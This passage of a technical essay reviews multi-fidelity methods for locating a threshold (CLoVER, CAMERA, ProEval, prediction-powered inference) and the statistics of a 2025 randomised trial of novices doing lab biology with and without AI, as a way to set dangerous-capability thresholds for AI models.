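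The scale factor is useful when a cheap source's output rises and falls with the truth but by a different amount. Suppose the cheap output rises by 3 whenever g rises by 1. Kennedy and O'Hagan's model handles this with ρ = 1/3. In CLoVER, the bias would have to rise by 2 whenever g rises by 1, which contradicts the assumption that bias and truth are independent. A CLoVER user would want to rescale the source first, which requires some paired runs.

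Le Gratiet (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes*, states the older model's assumption that once the cheap output at x is known, cheap runs at other inputs add nothing to the prediction of the expensive output at x. The paper also gives formulas for estimating ρ and δ. If δ has an unknown constant average, the formula for its variance divides by the number of expensive runs minus two. Two expensive runs therefore provide no information about how much δ varies, and three provide barely any. Le Gratiet found that prior assumptions about the parameters had little effect on the predictions but could strongly affect the stated uncertainty, which matters as much as the prediction in a safety decision.

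Kennedy and O'Hagan's model also ranks its sources in a chain from least to most accurate. *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model* (2021) replaces the chain with a network, because nobody can rank its five simulators of heavy-ion collisions this way. CLoVER doesn't need a ranking, because it compares every cheap source directly with the truth. This would suit benchmarks, since a multiple-choice exam isn't obviously more or less accurate than a long simulated research task.

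The older model is still used. *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) applies it to climate-type simulations and trains the difference term on runs at shared inputs. *Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources* (2026) compares it with a model that, like CLoVER's, represents each source's discrepancy explicitly. When the sources were strongly correlated, all the multi-source models were about equally accurate and beat a Gaussian process that used only the expensive source. The explicit-discrepancy model also performed well when the correlation was weaker, so CLoVER's form seems the better default when the cheap source's quality is unknown.

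### Contour entropy

To choose its next run, CLoVER needs a single number for how uncertain the boundary is. At each input, it divides the possible values of g into three groups: below −ε, between −ε and ε, and above ε. (Ishibashi and colleagues' stopping rule uses a similar three-way split.) The surrogate, meaning the fitted Gaussian process, gives the probability of each group, and the entropy at that input is

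H(x) = −P(below) ln P(below) − P(within) ln P(within) − P(above) ln P(above)

Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty from information theory. It is zero when one group has a probability of 100%. It is 0.11 when the probabilities are 98%, 1% and 1%, and reaches its maximum of 1.10 when each is one third. The *contour entropy* is the average of H(x) over the range of inputs.

Marques and colleagues set ε at each input to twice the surrogate's standard deviation, so the band narrows as the surrogate's uncertainty falls. On a test function, one standard deviation worked slightly better than two, and three worked considerably worse. They kept two because a narrow band concentrates the runs near the part of the boundary already found, and the search may then miss a separate part.

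The acquisition rule chooses the source i and the input x with the highest value of

(expected reduction in contour entropy from running source i at x) / (cost of that run)

Like the stepwise uncertainty reduction of Bect and colleagues, CLoVER plans only one run ahead. It compares sources by dividing the expected reduction in contour entropy by the cost of the run. Suppose a cheap run costs 0.001 and would reduce contour entropy by 0.0001 on average, while an expensive run costs 1 and would reduce it by 0.05. The reduction per unit of cost is 0.1 for the cheap run and 0.05 for the expensive one, so CLoVER chooses the cheap run, even though the expensive run would reduce entropy 500 times as much.

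After many cheap runs, most of the remaining uncertainty about g is about the bias, and more cheap runs hardly reduce it. Their expected benefit falls towards zero, so the algorithm eventually switches to the expensive run because it is better value. But if the surrogate underestimates the bias, it overestimates the value of cheap runs, and the algorithm delays the expensive run that would expose the mistake.

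### The test function

Before applying CLoVER to the reactor, Marques and colleagues tested it on a function of two inputs whose zero contour has several bends. They made two approximations of this function by adding sine waves with heights of 1 and 3. A run of the true function used 1 unit of the budget, and runs of the approximations used 0.01 and 0.001 units. All three were noise-free.

CLoVER first evaluated all three sources at the same ten random inputs. One typical search finished after 17 runs of the true function and 68 of each cheap source, at a total cost of 17.8. Across 100 searches with different starting inputs, the median cost was 18.1, compared with 38.0 when CLoVER could use only the true function. At a cost of 18, the searches without cheap sources still had a median contour entropy of 0.19, compared with 0.315 at the start of the typical search.

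A saving of about half is substantial, but some details make it less impressive. Of the 17 runs of the true function, ten belonged to the starting set, so the algorithm chose only seven. The 136 runs of the faster sources together used about 0.75 units of computation, so speeding those sources up further would have saved almost nothing. The size of the saving also depends on which single-source method is used for comparison. Bect and colleagues' rule, which also uses only the true function, stopped after a median of 33 runs, although its final error was larger on average than CLoVER's.

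The biases were also easy to learn because they vary slowly. The smaller sine wave completes just over half a cycle between opposite corners of the input space, and the larger one completes about one and a half. The true function contains a wave with more than four cycles across its range. The cheap sources reproduced all of the true function's fine detail and added only a slowly varying error, which ten paired runs were enough to estimate. A benchmark that missed the fine detail would have a bias at least as irregular as the function itself, and its readings would be much less useful.

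### The reactor

The full reactor simulation solves the equations of heat and flow on a grid, which takes a lot of compute. The reduced-order model takes less, because it approximates the reactor's state by combining a small number of typical patterns. Marques and colleagues already knew that the critical Damköhler number was 0.165, so their search from 0.16 to 0.17 was a test of the method.

CLoVER started by running both simulations at two random inputs. It then ran the biased simulation 11 times across the range and the accurate one at steps 12 and 14, which located the crossing at 0.165 with confidence. Eight more runs of the biased simulation made a second crossing elsewhere in the range unlikely, and the search ended after 22 steps. It used the accurate simulation four times in all, including the two starting runs. Even at the smallest difference in compute between the two simulations,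 all the biased runs together used about a twentieth of the compute of one accurate run.

Marques and colleagues did not report how many expensive runs a search without the cheap model would need. As a rough comparison, an engineer who is sure there is only one crossing could use bisection to narrow its location to an interval of about 0.0006, or 6% of the range, with four error-free expensive runs. On a problem this simple, the cheap model may have been useful mainly for checking whether there was a second crossing, since an engineer using bisection has to assume there isn't one.

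The reactor search also needed human judgement about how smooth the functions were. Poloczek, Wang and Frazier, who developed the statistical model that CLoVER uses, had recommended starting with length scales equal to the width of the search range, which was 0.01 here. Marques and colleagues found that this suited only very smooth functions. They instead set the starting values by hand, to 0.002 for the true function and 0.0005 for the bias, and the software adjusted them as data came in.

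The length scale strongly affects how much a paired run appears to reveal about the bias. With the kernel used for the reactor and a length scale of 0.01, the biases at two points half the search range apart have a correlation of 0.83, so the two starting runs would have seemed to reveal the bias nearly everywhere. With a length scale of 0.0005, the correlation falls to 0.14 at a distance of only a tenth of the range, so each paired run is informative only about the bias close to it. Two paired runs cannot show which length scale is right. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from the data alone tend to need more runs and can be sensitive to the random starting points, while estimates based on prior guesses normally work well if the guesses are reasonable. Someone familiar with similar simulations could make a reasonable guess for the reactor.

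### Noise can be bought off, but bias can't

Bogunovic and colleagues studied a different trade-off in *Truncated Variance Reduction* (TruVaR). In their problem, every reading is unbiased, but the user can pay more for a less noisy one. At each step, TruVaR chooses the reading that gives the largest reduction in variance at unclassified locations per unit of cost. It ignores any reduction below a target variance, and lowers the target once every unclassified location has reached it.

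Bogunovic and colleagues tested TruVaR on an artificial function with three grades of reading, whose noise variances were 0.05, 0.001 and 0.000001 and whose costs were 2, 10 and 15. LSE, the lake algorithm, had to use one grade throughout, and its best grade changed as the budget grew. TruVaR could mix the grades, and it was consistently more accurate than LSE with any single grade. They also proved that TruVaR's cost guarantee is roughly as good as that of the best single grade, so the user does not have to know in advance which grade is best.

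This describes the choice of size for a human-uplift trial well, since adding participants raises the cost but reduces the noise. A small trial could be enough for a model far from the threshold, while a model close to it would justify a large one.

Treating readings as noisy but unbiased is a poor description of a benchmark, whose main error is bias. Suppose a cheap source has a noise variance of 0.05 and, as in the earlier example, a bias with a variance of 0.25, so the total error variance of one reading is 0.30. Averaging 50 readings at the same input reduces the noise variance to 0.001, but the total is still 0.251 because all 50 readings contain the same bias. The correct standard deviation for g is then 0.45. A user who entered the readings as unbiased would get 0.03 and be far too confident in a biased estimate.

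### Later methods

*mfEGRA* (Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox, 2019) keeps CLoVER's surrogate but chooses each run in two steps. It first chooses the input where g is most likely to lie close to zero, relative to the uncertainty there, and then the source that should provide the most information near the boundary per unit of computing time. An engineer can therefore take a rule designed for one source and add the choice of source afterwards. *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling* (2026) also chooses the location first and the fidelity second.

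Renganathan, Rao and Navon (2022) objected in *CAMERA* that CLoVER has to learn a separate bias for every lower-fidelity source, which becomes impractical when there are many sources or when the user can vary accuracy continuously. CAMERA treats fidelity as an additional input, s, which runs from 0 to 1. Simulations with similar values of s should give similar results, just as simulations with similar values of the other inputs, x, do. CAMERA therefore replaces the separate biases with a single Gaussian process over x and s.

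The table shows costs in units of one expensive run. The studies used different stopping rules, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Problem | With cheap sources | Expensive source only | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLoVER | Test function | 18.1 | 38.0 | 52% |
| mfEGRA | Same function and cheap sources | 26 | 48 | 46% |
| mfEGRA | Acoustic horn | 19 | 25 | 24% |
| CAMERA | Same function, other cheap versions | 60 | 110 | 45% |

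The acoustic horn was a simulation with three uncertain inputs, and the engineers wanted to know when it would reflect too much sound. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the smaller saving to the cheap model needing only 40 times less computation than the expensive one. That is probably not the whole explanation, because in the one horn search for which they give the counts, the 76 cheap runs took about as much computation as two expensive runs, while the search used 31 expensive runs. The starting set matters more, since its ten paired runs took as much computation as 10.25 expensive runs, over half of the 19. The saving on the horn rose to 45% when the method could choose inputs only from a list drawn in advance.

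CAMERA's figures come from running each search for 100 steps after the starting set and comparing the final maps, which looked similar. In a more informative test, Renganathan and colleagues used coarse, medium and fine meshes to simulate a gas turbine blade that fails when the stress on it is too high. The coarse simulation never reached the failure threshold, so used alone it would have given a failure probability of zero instead of the true 0.4%. But stress rose and fell together in all three simulations, and CAMERA still found the failure region while using the fine mesh for only about a fifth of its runs. A proxy that never crosses the threshold can therefore be useful, provided that runs of a more accurate model are used to measure its error.

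CAMERA assumes that the sources lie along a known scale of fidelity, so it doesn't have to learn each bias separately. Mesh size provides such a scale for simulations, but benchmarks have no obvious equivalent. CAMERA also assumes that every simulation is free of noise, so in its present form it can't be used with human trials.

A review from November 2026 by two of mfEGRA's developers, *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, groups CLoVER, mfEGRA and CAMERA together as ways of choosing both the input and the source. The review also stresses that a cheap model can have a large systematic bias and still be valuable if it is strongly correlated with the expensive one. It gives a formula for a simpler task, estimating an average, that shows how correlation and price interact. With one cheap source and a fixed budget, the squared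 error as a fraction of what the expensive source alone would achieve is

(√(1 − r²) + r√c)²

where r is the correlation between the two sources and c is the cheap source's price as a fraction of the expensive one's. If the cheap source costs a thousandth as much and the correlation is 0.9, the squared error falls to 22% of its original value. If the correlation is 0.5, it falls only to 78%, and even a free source would bring it no lower than 75%. A low price can't make up for a weak correlation. The review lists as an open challenge the case in which the correlation itself changes from one region of the input space to another.

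An unreliable cheap source can also make a search worse. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, studied the related task of finding a function's maximum. They gave a standard multi-source method a cheap source that was unrelated to the function, at a fifth of the price. Over 100 repetitions, the method did worse on average than its single-source version and had not caught up by the end of the budget. Mikkola and colleagues suspect that it spent too much on learning that the sources were unrelated. They propose running an expensive-only search alongside and following that search's choices unless the multi-source model's uncertainty about the point it would measure next is already low. They prove a limit on how much worse this can do than the expensive-only search, but the proof assumes that the kernel covering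 both sources, and hence the relationship between them, is known.

### What the methods assume

CLoVER and its relatives rely on five assumptions, although individual methods relax some of them. All five are reasonable for the reactor.

1. An unbiased source exists. For the reactor, this is true by definition, because the aim was to find where the full simulation becomes unstable. A real reactor might behave differently.
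2. The user can run that source at any input. The Damköhler number is a setting in a program, so an engineer can try 0.1650 and then 0.1651.
3. The user knows the noise and the cost of each source in advance. A simulation gives the same answer every time, and its running time is fairly predictable.
4. The bias is smooth, and the user can learn it from paired runs. In the reactor search, this depended on length scales that people had chosen by hand.
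5. The function doesn't change during the search. The equations for the reactor are the same at step 22 as at step 1.

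## ProEval: level sets used to test AI models

The closest published use of these methods on AI models is Google DeepMind's *ProEval*, from April 2026. It is meant to reduce the time and money spent on benchmarks. Large models are slow to answer, grading often requires paid experts or another large model, and developers rerun the same benchmarks after even minor changes. ProEval tests a model on a small share of the questions and predicts how it would do on the rest.

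In ProEval, the input x is a test question and f(x) is one model's score on it, just as x was a location on the lake and f(x) was the chlorophyll level there. In the experiments, the score is 1 if the model fails the question and 0 if it succeeds, so the superlevel set contains the questions the model fails. A failure is a wrong answer or, on safety datasets, a judgement that disagrees with human raters. The method estimates the average of f, which is the model's failure rate on the whole benchmark, and can also search for individual failures.

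### A prior built from other models' scores

Gotovos and colleagues fitted their kernel for the lake to a separate set of chlorophyll data. *ProEval* computes its kernel from the scores of models that have already taken the same benchmark. The starting estimate for each question is the share of these earlier models that failed it. The kernel value for two questions is the covariance of the earlier models' scores on them, which is positive if models tend to fail both or pass both.

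Suppose four earlier models have answered three questions, and ignore noise.

| Question | Earlier models that failed it | Estimate before testing | If the new model fails A | If the new model passes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1, 2 and 3 | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 2 and 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | | 58% | 83% | 33% |

Both of the earlier models that failed A also failed B, so if the new model fails A, the estimate for B rises to 100%. Scores on C were unrelated to scores on A, so the estimate for C stays the same.

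The method chooses the question that would most reduce the variance of the estimated average. Testing A would remove 82% of that variance, B 27% and C 9%, so it chooses A. The method can also pick a whole batch in advance, as in the lake example.

This kernel doesn't allow for a new model that breaks the pattern of earlier ones. If every earlier model failed a question, the kernel assigns that question zero variance. The method then predicts with certainty that the new model will fail it too, so it treats testing the model on that question as uninformative.

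If no model has taken the benchmark yet, the method can compare the wording of the questions instead. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, and questions with similar numbers get similar predictions. In this harder setting, one version beat random sampling on six of nine datasets.

### How much testing it saves

Google DeepMind researchers tested the method on nine datasets covering mathematics, reasoning, law, images and safety judgements. They compared it with random sampling and with four "active testing" methods, which use a simpler statistical model to choose questions and then reweight the answers to correct for that choice. The table gives the average error across the nine datasets in estimating Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate from 1% of the questions.

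| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random questions, no information from other models | 6.7 |
| Best of the four active-testing methods | 7.1 |
| Random questions, prior from other models | 2.7 |
| Chosen questions, prior from other models | 1.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the other models' scores, and choosing the questions well adds a smaller amount.

In the main result, the baselines needed 8 to 65 times as many questions as the new method to come within one percentage point of the true score. This comparison covers Gemini 2.5 Flash on four of the datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (here, professional law), Jigsaw (toxic comments) and GQA (questions about images). The new method often needed only one or two questions. Two answers provide very little information about a model, so an estimate that accurate must come almost entirely from the earlier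 models' scores.

To search for failures, ProEval keeps the questions that the Gaussian process predicts are likely failures, then tests the one with the highest variance. It can choose questions from anywhere in the likely failure region because the aim is to collect varied failures, whereas LSE, the lake algorithm, measures close to the threshold because it has to draw a boundary. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, 48% of the questions ProEval chose were failures, compared with 17% of random ones. On GSM8K, the figures were 30% and 7%.

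The method can also have a second AI model write new questions that resemble those the tested model is likely to fail. With one version, GPT-5 failed 19% of the new StrategyQA-style questions, compared with 5% of questions written without such guidance. The second model also writes the answer key, which is sometimes wrong. The researchers checked 80 questions by hand and found that 90% of its answers were correct.

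### When the method declines to estimate

Earlier models help only if they resemble the new one. *ProEval* therefore compares the models' question-by-question scores on other benchmarks, clusters models that make similar mistakes, and builds the prior only from the new model's cluster. If that cluster has fewer than three earlier models, *ProEval* gives no estimate.

In 78 tests on six benchmarks, the method withheld its estimate 17 times. The other 61 estimates had an average error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.9 points for all 78, so the 17 withheld estimates would have been wrong by about 8 points on average. But using every other model, with no clustering and no withheld estimates, gave an average error of 2.8 points over all 78 tests. Some of the benefit of withholding estimates therefore comes from avoiding errors that the clustering itself causes when it discards too many models.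 A stricter rule, which required the new model's scores to have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with those of some other model, reduced the average error to 1.7 points but withheld 42 of the 78 estimates.

An estimate based on unsuitable models can be very poor. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, makes different mistakes from most of the others tested. On GSM8K, the method's estimate of Gemma's failure rate was off by 30 points, compared with 6 for random sampling with the same number of questions.

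A model ahead of all earlier ones might also make different mistakes from them. It would then fall into a cluster of its own, and the method would give no estimate. This is the correct result, but the developer would have to test the model in the ordinary way. If the benchmarks used for clustering are easy, however, the new model will get nearly everything right, as other strong models do, and will join their cluster. The method would then give an estimate, but the model's real lead would be on questions that every earlier model failed, and for those the prior sets the probability of failure at 1.

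The experiments don't test this case. Each one held out one model and drew on the others regardless of their age, so the candidates for predicting Gemini 2.5 Flash included the newer Gemini 3 Pro. A harder test would use only models released before the model being predicted.

The researchers also proved a limit on the estimate's error, but this limit is informative only when there are more earlier models than questions. They suggest that a developer with many training checkpoints could meet this condition. Their GSM8K experiment did not meet it, with 1,319 questions and at most 15 other models. The proof also assumes that the new model's scores come from the same Gaussian process as the earlier models' scores, which might not hold after a large jump in capability.

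### Level sets over questions and over models

Locating a dangerous-capability threshold uses the same mathematics on different inputs.

| | *ProEval* | Locating a dangerous-capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A test question | An AI model |
| Function | One model's score on the question | The log uplift people get from the model |
| Superlevel set | Questions the model fails | Models above the threshold |
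| Available inputs | 700 to 2,000 per benchmark | A few dozen |
| One measurement | One graded answer | One human-uplift trial |
| Earlier functions to learn from | One for each model already tested | None |

The last row may matter as much as the number of inputs. Every earlier model provides a complete function over the same questions, so the researchers can calculate how results on different questions are correlated. The search for a crossing point has only one function, g(x). To learn in the same way how uplift from one model relates to uplift from another, researchers would need human trials of the same models on many different tasks. The nine ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues collected don't provide that data.

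Testing a model on fewer questions makes a proxy benchmark cheaper, but benchmarks are already cheap compared with trials, and the saving doesn't reduce proxy bias. ProEval also produces a different output, a map of one model's strengths, though this could still help a developer choose tasks for a human trial.

Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, made such a map for mathematics. Their system, ACE, used a language model to divide the subject into 78 capabilities, such as Bayesian inference or Taylor series, and write 8,529 problems to test them. A text encoder and a second program placed the capabilities on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. A Gaussian process over the map predicted a model's score on capabilities it hadn't attempted. This works only if scores change smoothly across the map. Afkanpour and colleagues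 assume they do, because models tend to perform similarly on related skills.

ACE tried two acquisition rules on the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini, using half the capabilities for learning and half for checking. One rule tested the capability with the highest variance, and the other tested the one that would most reduce the average variance. Prediction errors fell at a similar rate under both, though the second rule reduced the Gaussian process's uncertainty faster. ACE's axes describe areas of mathematics for one model at a time, so they are not a capability scale in the sense used here.

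### Correcting many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones

A different group of methods corrects a cheap source's bias without a kernel or any assumption of smoothness. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

(average prediction over all items) − (average of prediction minus truth over the labelled items)

where the labelled items are those that also have an expensive, trusted measurement.

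Suppose an automated grader passes 70% of 10,000 answers. Experts grade a random 200 of those answers and pass 64%, while the grader passed 72% of the same 200. The grader's pass rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected pass rate for all 10,000 is 62%. If the grader and the experts disagreed on 24 of the 200 answers, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 4.8 points. With the experts' 200 grades alone, it would be plus or minus 6.7 points.

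With the same approach, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels instead of 449, and detecting deforestation in the Amazon took 21 instead of 35. The predictions can come from any system, however inaccurate, but bad ones don't reduce the number of labels needed. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the formula for the required number of labels becomes the ordinary sample-size formula when the predictions carry no information.

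*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best share of items to send to the expensive rater. That share is √(c·m/(1 − m)), where c is the price of a cheap rating as a fraction of the price of an expensive one, and m is the cheap rater's mean squared error as a fraction of the variance of the expensive ratings. In the grading example m is 0.52, so if the automated grader costs a hundredth as much as an expert, experts should grade about 10% of the answers. If m exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is about 0.99 here, the cheap ratings aren't worth buying and the expert should rate everything.

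A refined version of the rule sends an item to the expensive rater more often when the cheap one is likely to be wrong. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of head-to-head comparisons between chatbots, the rule estimated one model's win rate against another using about 40% of the usual budget. Both raters were AI models. The rule's settings came from comparisons between other chatbots, and the gain was smaller when the researchers had to learn them from the first 200 items.

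*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) applies a similar correction to whole benchmarks. Like Google DeepMind's method, its method uses earlier models' results to predict a new model's answers and to choose questions. However, it draws each question at random with a known probability and uses the answers to correct the prediction. With enough questions, the confidence interval is valid even if the new model resembles none of the earlier ones, and poor predictions only make it wider. The method matched the precision of uniform random sampling with up to five times fewer questions. Google DeepMind reports a larger reduction, but this method seems the better choice for a model that may be unlike its predecessors. The guarantee covers only the model's accuracy on that fixed set of questions.

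In the grading example, the correction works because the 200 answers are a random sample of the 10,000, so the grader's average error on them is a fair estimate of its average error on the rest. To measure uplift, the items would be models, with cheap ratings from the benchmark and expensive ones from human trials. The older models tested in trials are not a random sample that represents a new model, so the benchmark's error may be different for the new one. Suppose trials of older models show that the benchmark's estimates are 0.10 too high on the log scale. If the benchmark gives a new model 0.65, the correction lowers this to 0.55, below the threshold of 0.69 for a doubling. But if the benchmark's estimate for the new model is actually 0.30 too low, the true value is 0.95, well above the threshold. More trials of older models would narrow the interval around the corrected estimate without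 removing this error.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* can adjust for some differences between the labelled and unlabelled items. One example uses labels from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014, on the assumption that the proportion of plankton had changed but plankton and debris each looked the same as before. The equivalent assumption for AI would be that new models are a different mix of the same kinds of model, which is implausible if a new model can do things no earlier model could.

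The method is better suited to use within a single trial. In a study like Gupta and colleagues', an AI grader could rate every written plan while experts rated a random sample, and the guarantee would hold because the sampled plans and the rest came from the same trial. The organisers would need to sample plans and correct the AI's ratings separately for each group, since the AI might rate plans written with AI help too highly.

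## The 2025 laboratory trial of novices with and without AI

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. That summer, Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a randomised trial to find out how much a model like that would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. For dangerous capabilities, this trial is the nearest equivalent to the full reactor simulation.

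### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician assigned them at random to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, textbooks, videos and other ordinary internet resources. The 77 in the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biological questions.

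Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using low-risk materials, they attempted five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. A warm-up task tested how accurately people could measure liquids, and the last involved measuring a quantity of RNA. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

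Participants knew whether they had AI, but the assessors who judged their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under coded names and mixed those from the two groups before the assessors saw them. Active Site registered the trial in advance, and registered its analysis plan before the analysts learned who was in which group. This mattered because some details changed along the way. For example, the researchers lowered the success criterion for producing the virus after the trial had ended, when they didn't know which group would benefit.

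The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a retrospective for METR by Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial. He puts the cost of developing two well-known biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so a benchmark is cheap mainly because developers can rerun it on the next model. Most of the trial's costs were fixed too, and Righetti thinks adding another model to a trial would be straightforward. The reactor's expensive runs each cost about the same, whereas the trial's largely fixed costs favour testing several models in one trial. Each model would still need enough participants of its own.

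Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use on each new model between trials. This is essentially the two-source scheme of the engineering methods. But some trial results will arrive after a model's release, which is tolerable only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards, and a developer that has published the model's weights can't do that.

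### What the trial found

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The table compares the success rates with those that the planners had assumed when they decided how many people to recruit.

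| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI | Actual risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

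The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference was closest to significant for growing cells, which people with AI also achieved about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant: 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without. But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, so one significant result is weak evidence.

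People with AI also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues split the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who completes the fifth has usually completed the fourth. A statistical model of how far each person got is a better guide, and it gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped.

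Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues also fitted one model to the results of all five tasks. It assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, and allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, it gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate refers to one task, whereas the main outcome covers the whole sequence. For the three core tasks together, the model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the fact, although the alternatives they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

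### Standard errors on the log scale

A Gaussian process needs each trial result as a log uplift with a standard error. On the log scale, the full width of a 95% interval is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. For the main outcome,

(ln 2.62 − ln 0.24) / 3.92 = (0.96 + 1.43) / 3.92 = 0.61

and for the pooled estimate,

(ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) / 3.92 = (0.96 + 0.30) / 3.92 = 0.32

The estimates are ln 0.79 = −0.24 and ln 1.42 = 0.35. Active Site would have needed about 3.6 times as many people to reduce the standard error from 0.61 to 0.32 by recruitment alone. The pooled analysis gets the same reduction by using the results of all five tasks and assuming that they are related, so the standard error of 0.32 depends on that assumption.

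Suppose a developer sets the threshold at a doubling of success, or 0.69 on this scale. Both intervals reach 0.96, so LSE, the lake algorithm, would leave the mid-2025 models unclassified. If the threshold is instead a fivefold increase, the example that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, it is 1.61, well above both intervals. The same trial would then be enough to classify the models as below the threshold, at least for novices doing these tasks.

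### Why 153 people gave so little information

The usual formula for the standard error of a log risk ratio shows where the noise comes from. With 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76, it is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

This is slightly higher than 0.61 because Hong and colleagues used a different method for their interval. The terms 1/4 and 1/5 account for nearly all of it, so it depends mostly on the number of successes, and the trial had nine. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If two more people with AI had succeeded and two fewer without it, the ratio would have been 1.97 instead of 0.79.

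The same formula gives a standard error of 0.28 with the success rates the planners assumed. They would have needed about 850 participants to get that precision with the rates that occurred. Their estimates for growing cells were reasonable, but they expected more than half of the control group to assemble DNA successfully, and only 18% did.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. The planners aimed for 90%, but given the control group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. The odds are successes divided by failures, so an odds ratio of 2 here means raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. The trial would have missed an improvement of that size almost two times in three. These figures use a significance level of 0.05. *Principles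 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.005 for new causal claims, and at that level the power would be below 10%.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows that a trial can reduce noise without recruiting more people, by using a task that a fair share of them can complete. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a standard task with bacteria. Four of the five people with AI succeeded within two attempts, as did three of the five without it. The formula gives a standard error of 0.43, which is smaller than Active Site's, even though the pilot had a fifteenth as many participants. The pilot still isn't better evidence than Active Site's trial, because the formula is unreliable for groups of five and staff helped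 anyone who got stuck.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend the opposite, a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because AI has little room to help if most people succeed without it. Such a task is good for finding out whether a model makes something newly possible, but poor for estimating a ratio, because the denominator then depends on the control group's few successes. The researchers also doubt that uplift trials should aim for statistical significance at all, and would prefer detailed observation of how people use the models. This could explain why a model helps or doesn't, but a level-set method still needs a numerical estimate and a standard error.

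### What forecasters expected

Forecasters, like the planners, had expected more. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts as 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters were closest, at about 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

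Uplift, though, depends on the ratio of the two forecasts. Dividing one median by the other gives 2.25 for the whole sample, 2 for the superforecasters and 1.33 for the virologists. The virologists badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their implied ratio is the closest of the three to the pooled estimate of 1.42. The comparison is rough because a ratio of medians isn't the median of individual ratios, and there were only 17 virologists.

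A Gaussian process that started from the median forecasts would have placed these models above the threshold for a doubling. The trial's main result had a standard error of 0.61, so it would have corrected that estimate only a little.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a larger effect would change their estimates of risk. If a future trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it, the median forecast for the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A developer could use estimates like these to choose a threshold, although the estimates are opinions and the forecasters had just been wrong about the trial.

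### Whether the trial is itself unbiased

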